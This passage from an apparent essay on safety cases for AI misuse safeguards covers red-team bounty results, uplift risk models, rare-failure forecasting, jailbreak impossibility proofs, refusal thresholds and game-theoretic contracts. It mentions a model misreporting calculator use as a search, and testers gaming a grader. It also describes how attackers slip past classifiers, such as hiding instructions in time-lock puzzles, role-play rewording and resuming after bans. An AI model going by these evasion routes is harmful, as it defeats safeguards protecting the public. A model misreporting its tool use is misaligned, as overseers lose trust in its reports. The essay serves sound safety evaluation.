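- The pay may be modest. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour, and a criminal who expects more might work longer.
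- Sharma and colleagues chose testers partly for their ethical judgment. Such people don't use stolen accounts or bribe employees.
- Testers sometimes aim at the prize instead of the safeguard. Many of the best reports reworded the harmful questions as harmless ones or drew out very long answers, which scored well with the automatic grader without being very useful.

Other differences make the testers' task easier than a real attacker's. Sharma and colleagues described the system to their testers and told them which answers had passed, whereas a novice who gets a recipe for a poison can't safely check it. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the public trial, although in ordinary service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. The net effect of these advantages and handicaps is unpredictable.

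Ordinary users also outnumber any red team. If one person in 1,000 has the right skill and patience, a group of 183 testers has an 83% chance of including no such person. A service with 100 million users would have about 100,000 of them, though most would never try an attack.

### Claims a safety case can make

The production classifier's results can support the claim that, in this trial, paid testers spent about 1,736 hours on one version of the system and found no universal jailbreak for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If success is equally likely in every hour, we can be 95% confident that such testers would need more than about 580 hours on average to find one. This lower bound applies to attackers like these at the time of the trial.

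This result is much weaker than the retailer's guarantee G1′, which allows an attacker in class B at most a 1% chance of success in 40 hours. An attacker who needs 580 hours on average has about a 7% chance of succeeding within 40. Lowering that to 1% would have required about 12,000 hours of testing without a success, and the result would still describe the average tester, not the best method available to anyone in B. The trial also concerned weapons and counted only high-risk flaws and universal jailbreaks, whereas a single answer with working attack code might break G1.

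A successful attack is firmer evidence than a failed one because it shows that the safeguard can fail, sets an upper limit on the effort needed to break it, and can be repeated by other people. So a provider learns more from hiring testers who are likely to succeed, and a safety case should include the successful attacks and the hours they took. It should also describe the searches that failed, including how many people took part, what they knew, what they stood to gain and when they stopped. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the testers failed because the safeguard was strong or because the test was short.

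Red-team evidence applies to the version that the testers attacked, so even a repair can leave a gap in the evidence. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how well the final configuration held up because the version it received was misconfigured. The six-hour result no longer described the released system exactly, and no new result replaced it.

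## From the cost of an attack to an estimate of risk

Red teams measure how long it takes to break a model's safeguards, but a provider deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much harm to expect afterwards. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find might put off a bored teenager but hardly delay someone who spends a year planning. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, written in 2025 by researchers at AISI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere, shows how an imaginary developer could use the hours red teamers needed to estimate the expected harm.

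### The claims

The top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected amount of some large-scale harm by more than a set limit. Three claims support it:

- C1: the model can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- C2: while the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its response policies, help along that pathway stays below the limit.
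- C3: the safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is on offer.

C2 has the form of an assume-guarantee contract, and C3 is the claim that most of C2's assumption holds. A novice is someone with almost no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The evidence for C2 starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of the pathway. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many each tester has succeeded with after each hour of work. Banning testers would interrupt the search, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a second team measures. The testers need at least the resources that novices have, and they earn more if they succeed. They hold no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer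 the model to pass.

### The uplift model

The paper calls its calculation an uplift model. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), and how long people persist before giving up (a distribution f(t) over time t). They also estimate the chance of success after time t without the model, p_none(t), and with an unprotected model, p_pre(t), for which they use tests of the model's capabilities. The expected yearly damage is

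R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

which is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success. The developer calculates R without the model, using p_none, and with the protected model, using p_post. The difference is the uplift. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for the no-AI case, evidently by mistake.)

Red teaming supplies p_post. If a novice with an unprotected model makes Q harmful requests per day, then r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days for finding jailbreaks and replacing accounts, so

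p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to get r answers, but don't change what the attacker can achieve with them. They reduce risk because some attackers give up before getting all r.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people start an attempt, of whom 80 give up after three months and 20 after a year. A success causes $1 billion in damage. Without AI, nobody succeeds within three months, and one in 2,000 of those who persist for a year succeeds. With an unprotected model, the chance of success after s months is 0.01% × s², which gives 0.09% after three months and 1.44% after twelve. Attackers want one answer a day. With safeguards, each answer also requires two days of jailbreaking and one day of replacing banned accounts, so a day's progress takes four days.

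A year of work against the safeguards therefore gets an attacker as far as three months with an unprotected model, and three months of work against them gets an attacker as far as about three weeks with an unprotected model. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.09% + 80 × 0.0056% ≈ 0.0225 a year.

| Invented case | Days needed for one day's progress | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year | Uplift |
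|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.01 | $10 million | – |
| Safeguards as tested | 4 | 0.0225 | $22.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Jailbreaking takes half as long | 3 | 0.04 | $40 million | $30 million |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak, bans still work | 2 | 0.09 | $90 million | $80 million |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that also avoids bans | 1 | 0.36 | $360 million | $350 million |

If the limit is $25 million a year, the developer can release the model as tested. But once jailbreaking takes half as long, the uplift more than doubles and exceeds the limit.

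Whether the uplift stays below the limit also depends on guesses that red teams cannot check. If 20 people a year made an attempt, the uplift would stay below the limit, at $6 million, even if jailbreaking time halved. If 500 did, it would be $62.5 million even with the safeguards working as tested. Comparisons between safeguards depend less on these guesses. In this example, the safeguards cut expected damage by a factor of 16, regardless of the number of attackers or the damage from a success. The model is therefore more useful for choosing which safeguard to improve than for judging whether the total risk is acceptable.

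### A month to respond

Safeguards can also fail suddenly, when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The developer in the paper commits to bringing the risk back under control within one month of noticing that it is on course to exceed the limit, by restricting access if necessary. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need.

To check whether a month is short enough, the paper simulates attackers who start at random times. On a chosen day the safeguards stop working, and the attackers keep the progress they have made and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected model. In the example run, the risk takes three months to reach the limit.

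That delay depends on the shape of the success curve. In the invented example, even short attempts have a small chance of success. When the safeguards fail, everyone already making an attempt progresses four times as fast, so expected damage immediately rises from $22.5 million to $90 million a year, leaving the developer no time to respond before the increase.

Suppose instead that nobody can succeed with less than six months' worth of unprotected help. The first person to reach that point had been trying for eight months when the jailbreak appeared, and had made two months' worth of progress. That person needs four more months, so a developer that reacts within one month has time to spare. A developer can therefore rely on the delay only if it can show that the pathway has a minimum length. The paper concedes that its argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and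 leaves harms that happen quickly as an open problem. These probably include some cyberattacks, since one piece of working attack code may be enough.

The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. Its testers keep working after release, watch public forums, and can buy jailbreaks on the black market. But a group that finds a jailbreak and keeps it private could go unnoticed for much longer. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, although it easily could.

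### Harm as a chain of steps

Sharma and colleagues use a simpler model to interpret the first bug-bounty test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A harmful project consists of N steps, and all of them must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets an answer as detailed as an unprotected model's, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that attackers get full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

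0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a project of 50 independent steps, the chance of completing all of them is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, with an unprotected model. With the classifiers it is 0.77^50, or about one in 470,000. The classifiers have cut the chance by a factor of about 36,000. (Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000 from simulated runs.)

If there is a 1% chance that the attacker has a universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers at every step, the chance of completing the project is at least 0.01 × 7.7%, or about one in 1,300. The classifiers have then cut that chance by a factor of only about 100. Doubling the project to 100 steps would raise the reduction calculated without a universal jailbreak to a factor of more than a billion, but the reduction with one would stay at about 100. However many steps there are, the reduction can never exceed one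 divided by the probability of a universal jailbreak.

Real jailbreaks usually fall between these extremes. Anthropic notes that some allow only minor misbehaviour while others allow a wide range of harmful answers, and that the industry has no agreed scale for their severity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost rises exponentially.

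The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of an attack only if a failure destroys earlier progress. Suppose an attack takes five turns and each jailbreak attempt works one time in ten. An attacker who can retry a failed turn needs 50 attempts on average, while one who has to start again after every failure needs about 111,000. Bans push attackers towards having to start again, but someone who has saved the earlier answers can often resume from a new account. Sharma and colleagues concede a similar point about their own model, since people without expertise can probably recover from some errors by asking further questions.

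OpenAI also tested universal jailbreaks, in which one jailbreak covers every turn. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of Nvidia chip, to search for them automatically, and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly impaired the model. With blocking on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI's repairs.

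Some of the universal jailbreaks that AISI's testers found for GPT-5.6 also worked throughout long hacking tasks, though the testers had the advantage of reading the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI continues testing after release, but the step-chain argument holds for GPT-5.6 only while no attacker has such a jailbreak.

### Estimates that experience cannot correct

A developer has no record of catastrophic misuse to check its risk estimate against, whereas an insurer can compare its estimate of house fires with last year's claims. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgment. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding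 12,000 expected deaths a year.

The probability of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 98.5% at the lower risk and 90% at the higher one. A decade without one would therefore provide very little evidence about which estimate was right, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

Experts can still help judge whether a risk is rising or falling. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made elite hacking skills widely available. But this was a pilot survey, and agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right.

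The success curves also add some uncertainty. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* relies on estimates of what novices can do with and without a model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) find that existing studies of this uplift have too few participants, lack control groups and use inconsistent methods, and that red-team reports rarely compare the model with ordinary tools such as web search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) adds that nobody can ethically carry out the attack plans that participants write, so how well the plans would work remains a judgment.

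Paid testers and trial participants also stand in for criminals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks, and that decision-makers often rely on these results without knowing where they stop applying.

The example safety case responds mainly by choosing pessimistic values. Its testers must be better at evading safeguards than the average novice, and they can attempt requests in any order and learn whether an answer was correct. The paper calls its uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but considers an uncertain model generally more useful than none. It also warns that overly pessimistic estimates would raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the argument as one of several possible routes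 and says developers would have to keep revising it.

To be cautious about evasion time, the developer can simply assume that attackers are faster than its testers. Choosing a cautious baseline is harder, because assuming that novices are already dangerous without AI reduces the harm that the calculation attributes to the model. A cautious developer therefore has to assume a low baseline. In the invented example, if one in 1,000 of the year-long attempts succeeded without AI, instead of one in 2,000, the uplift with safeguards would fall from $12.5 million to $2.5 million.

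### The argument in 2026

Developers have started to argue in a similar way. One of Anthropic's Risk Reports bases part of its assessment of chemical and biological weapons on the availability of effective universal jailbreaks and on how Anthropic fixes them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post, notes that the August 2026 edition formalises its argument about misaligned models more fully than its argument about these weapons. Outside review could improve both arguments. When the evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed another part of the February edition, on AI that automates research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

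Claim C1 of the example safety case limits the danger to novices. But the five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found no strong relationship in its estimates between attackers' skill and how much AI raised their chance of success. A developer whose safety case covers only novices therefore needs a separate argument for skilled people, which could rest on vetting them or on showing that they gain little from AI.

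C3 had a more basic problem. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere, according to Webull, an investment platform.

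The evasion time that testers had measured against the full safeguards did not apply to those 50,000 people. The example safety case supports C3 with the developer's promise to follow its procedures and the judgment that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Neither would have revealed this gap, which arose inside the company. The developer would also have to check automatically that the classifiers are running on every route into the model, much as a plant can compare its safety controller's program with a stored copy.

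## Separate promises for ordinary users and for attackers

The example safety case estimates the harm done by people who set out to cause it. Most of the retailer's customers only want to know where their lamp is, and the provider can make a promise about them too. It needs a different form, so a provider that serves both kinds of user should make two commitments:

- The rate commitment covers ordinary users. Over D, the expected mix of their requests, the probability of a seriously harmful answer is at most ε.
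- The cost commitment covers attackers. No attacker in class B gets the harmful answer for less than c, measured in hours or money.

Nobody could keep the cost commitment if it were taken literally, because an attacker might find a jailbreak by luck on the first try. In practice it has to mean that anyone in B who spends less than c has at most some small chance of success. The retailer's G1′ already has this form, with c set at 40 hours and the chance capped at 1%.

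The two commitments need separate numbers, because ε is an average over requests while c depends on the easiest attack available. If one odd sentence always defeats the safeguards but no ordinary user would ever type it, the failure rate for ordinary users is zero, yet an attacker needs only a few seconds to copy the sentence.

### Attackers choose their share of the traffic

Suppose a provider receives a million ordinary requests a month and gives a seriously harmful answer to one in a million, so it expects one failure a month. In the same month, twenty attackers make 500 attempts each, and one attempt in 1,000 works, which adds ten expected failures. The combined rate is 11 failures in 1,010,000 requests, or about 11 per million. This combined rate overstates the risk from an ordinary request about elevenfold and understates the risk from an attacker's request about ninetyfold.

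| Invented case | Ordinary failures | Failures from attacks | Combined rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Attackers make ten times as many attempts | 1 | 100 | 92 |
| Ordinary traffic grows a hundredfold | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |

The model is the same in all three cases. A provider that promised at most 20 failures per million would break its promise in the second case because twenty people made more attempts. In the third case its failure rate would look excellent, although the attackers got as much as before. Attackers decide how many attempts to make, so the provider can't fix their share of the traffic in advance.

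The commitment about how much time an attack takes avoids this problem. If one attempt in 1,000 works and each takes two minutes, an attacker needs about 33 hours on average to succeed, however many customers the provider has. The provider can also increase that time without changing any answers. If it bans each account after 50 attempts and a new account takes an hour to set up, a success takes about 20 hours more.

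### Estimating a rate

To support an ε of one in a million by plain sampling, a provider needs about three million ordinary requests without a failure. It also needs a very accurate grader. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people will have to read about 300 false alarms from that sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, treats probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too low for plain sampling.

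The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of requests by the failure probability, as in the example above, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish and failures to refuse.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses real traffic to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next answer. A grader checks these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

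They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and most predictions fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the model's habit of using the browser tool as a calculator and presenting this as a search. For that model, assuming that nothing would change since the previous release worked about as well overall as replaying conversations. Replaying helped most when a rate did change. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. This suggests that difficult prompts are a poor guide to what ordinary users will experience.

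Replaying old conversations can miss rare failures and new attacks. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The old conversations probably include some from attackers, but those people wrote their messages for the old model, and anyone attacking the new one can write different messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. For each test question, they estimate the probability that it draws out a harmful answer. This is often tiny but not zero, even for questions the model nearly always refuses. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. They find that for large n it roughly follows

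−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where they fit C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose one question in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third each time. The formula then predicts that one question in 100,000 draws out a harmful answer at least 1.7% of the time, and one in a million at least 6.5% of the time. A test that asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

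Jones and colleagues tried this on machine-written questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings the share was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt. It can extend the evidence for a failure rate to many more questions than were tested, but it can't show how much effort an attacker would need to cause a failure.

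Other methods sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. One of them needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) requires the model's weights, so a provider could use it but most outside testers could not.

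Evidence for c has to come from people and programs that try to break the safeguards. Checking c after release is also harder. A provider can repeat its rate measurement on new traffic, but it may never notice the attackers who succeeded with the least effort.

### The resilience gap and the system cards

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes a "resilience gap" that seems to measure the difference between the two commitments. It is the share of safe answers to plainly worded harmful requests, minus the share of safe answers when testers apply jailbreaks to the same requests. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack.

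*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with published weights on 264 harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when the models were asked plainly to 18.65% under jailbreak attempts. For violent crime it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, the two subjects that models handled most safely when asked plainly, had the largest increases.

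Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have resisted the jailbreaks, but Maple and colleagues point out that they may instead have misunderstood the reworded requests. The percentages are also rough. On a human-labelled sample, the automatic judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag 37.9% of answers even from a model that gave no unsafe ones. The benchmark's figures are far lower, so the judge's error rates on the full benchmark must differ from those on the sample.

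The resilience gap is the difference between two rates, neither of which is quite what a provider needs. Every baseline request is harmful, so the baseline rate isn't ε, the failure rate for ordinary users. The attacks are fixed single messages, so the rate under attack doesn't measure how much effort an adaptive attacker would need to succeed.

System cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's tests, also mostly give rates. Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 report on harmful and benign requests separately. In its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave harmless answers to 98.76% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.08% of benign ones. Its predecessor had wrongly refused 0.05%, a difference smaller than the margins of error.

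OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers' requests resembled those in the tests and each try had the same independent chance of success, Astra would comply after about 12 tries on average, and Sol after two or three. That is a large improvement, but making 12 tries still takes only modest effort. OpenAI's classifiers and bans would increase the effort required.

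### Proofs about the worst case

MLCommons quotes a draft ISO/IEC text which states that "jailbreaks cannot be completely prevented". Researchers have proved narrower claims, each with its own conditions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types anything. Their main theorem requires that α is above zero and that P₋ behaves badly on average after any prompt. It also requires that text from P₋ differs enough from text from P₊ for each sentence to supply, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which component wrote it. Finally, the model's weights must stay fixed and the prompt must be allowed to be long enough. Some prompt then makes the whole model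 behave almost as badly as P₋. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/η + log 4)

where η is how far the model's behaviour score may remain from that of P₋.

This works because the model predicts new text from the text so far. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β. If α is one in 66 million and β is 6, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 400, so three make the odds even.

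Under the formula, ε and c may be only loosely connected. If training makes the bad component 1,000 times rarer, ordinary users should see far fewer failures, but an attacker needs only log(1,000)/6 ≈ 1.15 extra sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and showing only the best-behaved one requires the same number of extra sentences from the attacker.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments on Llama models roughly fit the theory. However, they tested traits such as agreeableness, and used a specially trained model in place of P₋ because nobody can extract the real component. The theorem doesn't apply if the model never learned the behaviour, and it doesn't cover classifiers outside the model. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length might also help. The theorem gives the length of a successful prompt, but not how long an attacker needs to find it.

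Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on classifiers that filter incoming messages. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, however many machines are used. In their construction, an innocent-looking message hides a harmful instruction locked in such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't tell the message from an innocent one.

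The theorem has five conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter can't look inside the model.
- The filter has to accept innocent messages, which must be highly varied.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues constructed to find and solve such puzzles.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses once considered artificial have led to real thefts. Their theorem rules out a general proof that a filter that uses little compute can protect any model, but it does not show that a particular filter fails on a particular model. The theorem also does not cover Anthropic's production system, because that system's probe reads the model's internal activity.

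They prove a similar result for filters that read answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. The result requires harm that nobody can recognise from the answer itself. A business plan that subtly excludes certain clients might meet this condition, but G1 fits it less well, because an expert can usually tell whether attack code works.

Certified defences come with a proof that they work against a stated kind of attack. Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 words to the end of a forbidden request and change nothing else. The defence can run a classifier on the whole message, then on the message without its last word, without its last two words, and so on up to the last 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the classifier would catch that request on its own, the defence works whatever words the attacker adds.

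But if a classifier wrongly flags one innocent text in 1,000, checking 21 versions of each message could lead the provider to refuse up to 2.1% of innocent messages. If the attacker can instead insert five words anywhere in what becomes a 100-word message, the provider has to check more than 75 million versions. The proof also fails if the attacker rewrites the request as a scene in a play, because no version contains the original words. In Maple and colleagues' tests, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while attacks that encoded or slightly altered the request did so 12.0–14.9% of the time. Certificates of this kind therefore cover some of the less effective attacks.

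### One refusal threshold for both commitments

The provider sees requests but not intentions, so a sceptic could object that the two commitments are separate only in wording and that one refusal threshold determines both.

A classifier's refusal threshold links the two promises. Suppose the classifier scores every request and refuses those that score above the threshold. Scores for ordinary requests follow a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for hostile requests follow one centered on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1.

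| Threshold | Ordinary requests refused, per million | Hostile requests that get through | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 15.9% | 6 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 1 | 158,655 | 0.13% | 741 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 makes an attack seven times as expensive, but it also makes the system refuse 17 times as many ordinary requests. A provider could keep both commitments by refusing everything. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". The rate commitment therefore also needs a limit on the share of ordinary requests that the provider wrongly refuses.

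The table makes the defender's position look better than it is, because attackers can reword their requests. If they lower their average score from 4 to 2, half of their requests pass a threshold of 2. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the filter can't distinguish hostile messages from innocent ones, so if it refuses 2% of innocent messages, it catches only about 2% of hostile ones.

A better classifier separates the two curves and improves both commitments at once. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. A provider that can't improve its classifier has to choose which commitment to favor, and may accept more wrongful refusals, as Anthropic did when it enlarged the safety margin of Claude Fable 5.

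Providers also know more about a user than they can learn from one request, which partly answers the sceptic. OpenAI has trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This amounts to a second, stricter threshold, but an attacker with a new account and a clean record still faces the ordinary one.

How much a strict threshold inconveniences ordinary users depends on who they are. The retailer's customers write about parcels, so their requests might score around −1 on the same scale, and a threshold of 2 would refuse about one in 740. A company that tests network security might send requests that score around 2, and the same threshold would refuse half of them. The provider could therefore set a strict threshold for the retailer and a looser one for the security company. But an attacker who could use either product would choose the security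 company's, so the looser threshold makes sense only if that company controls who can use it.

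## Contracts that model what the attacker wants

The provider's cost commitment sets the cost of an attack but doesn't show who will attack at that cost. To predict that, a contract has to treat the people around a model as players with goals who act according to what they stand to gain and lose.

### Two programs that share a file

The formal version of this idea started with programs. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) studies how to construct two programs automatically when each has its own specification. In its main example, both programs sometimes need exclusive use of a resource such as a file. Each specification requires that the programs never use the file at the same time, and that a program that asks for the file eventually gets it.

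If the two programs cooperate fully, they can take strict turns. But if one requests the file once and never again, the other waits forever. There is no solution if the designer instead requires each program to meet its specification whatever the other does, because an obstructive program can open the file out of turn.

Chatterjee and Henzinger's solution is to let each program obstruct the other, but not at the price of its own specification. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the two specifications, the designer looks for a pair of programs with three properties:

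- Program 1, running with any version of program 2, satisfies Φ₂ → Φ₁.
- Program 2, running with any version of program 1, satisfies Φ₁ → Φ₂.
- The two programs together satisfy both specifications.

Program 1 must therefore work with every partner that meets its own specification. For the shared file, the method produces Peterson's protocol, a standard solution that programmers had originally found by hand. Each program announces that it wants the file, then gives the other priority. It waits only while the other also wants the file and still has priority.

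Such pairs correspond to the secure equilibria defined in *Games with Secure Equilibria* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski, 2004). In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own plan. A secure equilibrium applies the same condition to players who care first about their own result and second about hurting their opponent. If both players are reaching their goals and one changes plan to harm the other, the harmed player can retaliate so that the first also fails.

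The definition fits the retailer quite well, because the retailer wants a working refund agent above all, and the provider could take the agent away if the retailer used its account against the provider's interests. It does not fit a customer whose main goal is a cyberattack, because once that customer has working attack code, the provider has nothing left to take away.

### Assuming that players are rational

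The condition Φ₂ → Φ₁ is risky on its own because player 1 can satisfy it by making Φ₂ false, as Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) point out in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*. This is vacuous satisfaction again, but here the component itself breaks the assumption. For example, a provider that promised good behaviour only to customers who follow its terms of use could write terms that nobody can follow. Chatterjee and Henzinger avoid this by also requiring the two finished programs to meet both specifications together.

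An equilibrium also requires the players to settle on matching plans, which a provider can't arrange with millions of customers. Brenguier and colleagues make the weaker assumption that nobody uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. The paper then looks for a strategy for each player that succeeds against all the undominated strategies of the others. Any such strategy for one player works with any such strategy for the others, so nobody has to coordinate.

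The assumption rules out pointless behaviour, such as an honest customer adding threats to a refund request when threats never help and sometimes cause delay. It doesn't rule out a thief who hides commands in an email, because the commands might work and take almost no effort to try. The retailer's agent would still have to withstand such commands.

In these theories a player either reaches a goal or misses it, whereas a business cares about how much it gains or loses. *Optimizing Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design* (Oh, Kang and colleagues, 2019) extends contracts to components that try to maximise one or more objectives, whether or not they cooperate. It includes ways to combine such contracts and check refinement, with case studies on connected and self-driving cars. A car joining a motorway could, for instance, assume that the drivers around it want to arrive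 soon and undamaged. This assumption rules out deliberate ramming without listing every manoeuvre the drivers might make, but the guarantee fails if one of them wants a crash.

A designer can also try to change what the players want to do. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021), a designer with a limited budget pays incentives so that the players' equilibria meet a stated goal. In the weak version, at least one equilibrium must meet the goal. In the strong version, an equilibrium must exist and every equilibrium must meet the goal. A safety case needs the strong version, because the provider can't choose which equilibrium its customers reach.

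### An inspection game for A2

Assumption A2, that the integrator uses the model for the purpose it declared, suits this treatment best. Suppose an integrator gains g from abuse that nobody detects, loses L if the provider catches it, and is caught with probability q. On average, abuse brings in

(1 − q) × g − q × L

which is negative when q is greater than g/(g + L). With g = $50,000 and L = $200,000, the provider has to catch more than 20% of abusers. If the integrator signed up with a stolen identity and would lose only $1,000, the provider has to catch more than 98%.

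The provider can now replace A2 with the assumption that every integrator would gain at most $50,000 from abuse and lose at least $200,000 if caught, but it must then guarantee a detection rate above 20%. This makes the provider responsible for part of what it had assumed about customers' conduct. It can test its detection rate by planting fake abusive accounts and counting how many its staff find.

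The formula assumes that an integrator who is caught gains nothing. If the provider detects the abuse only after the integrator has profited, the integrator keeps g, and deterrence requires q × L to be greater than g. The detection rate needed to deter the established business then rises from 20% to 25%. No detection rate deters the thief using a stolen identity, who gains $49,000 even if always caught.

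*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to data-protection audits. A firm complies if the cost of complying is below the probability of detection times the sum of the penalty and its other losses. The paper concludes that regulators gain more from better detection than from higher penalties. This follows from the formula, since doubling the probability of detection doubles the firm's expected loss, while doubling the penalty doubles only part of it.

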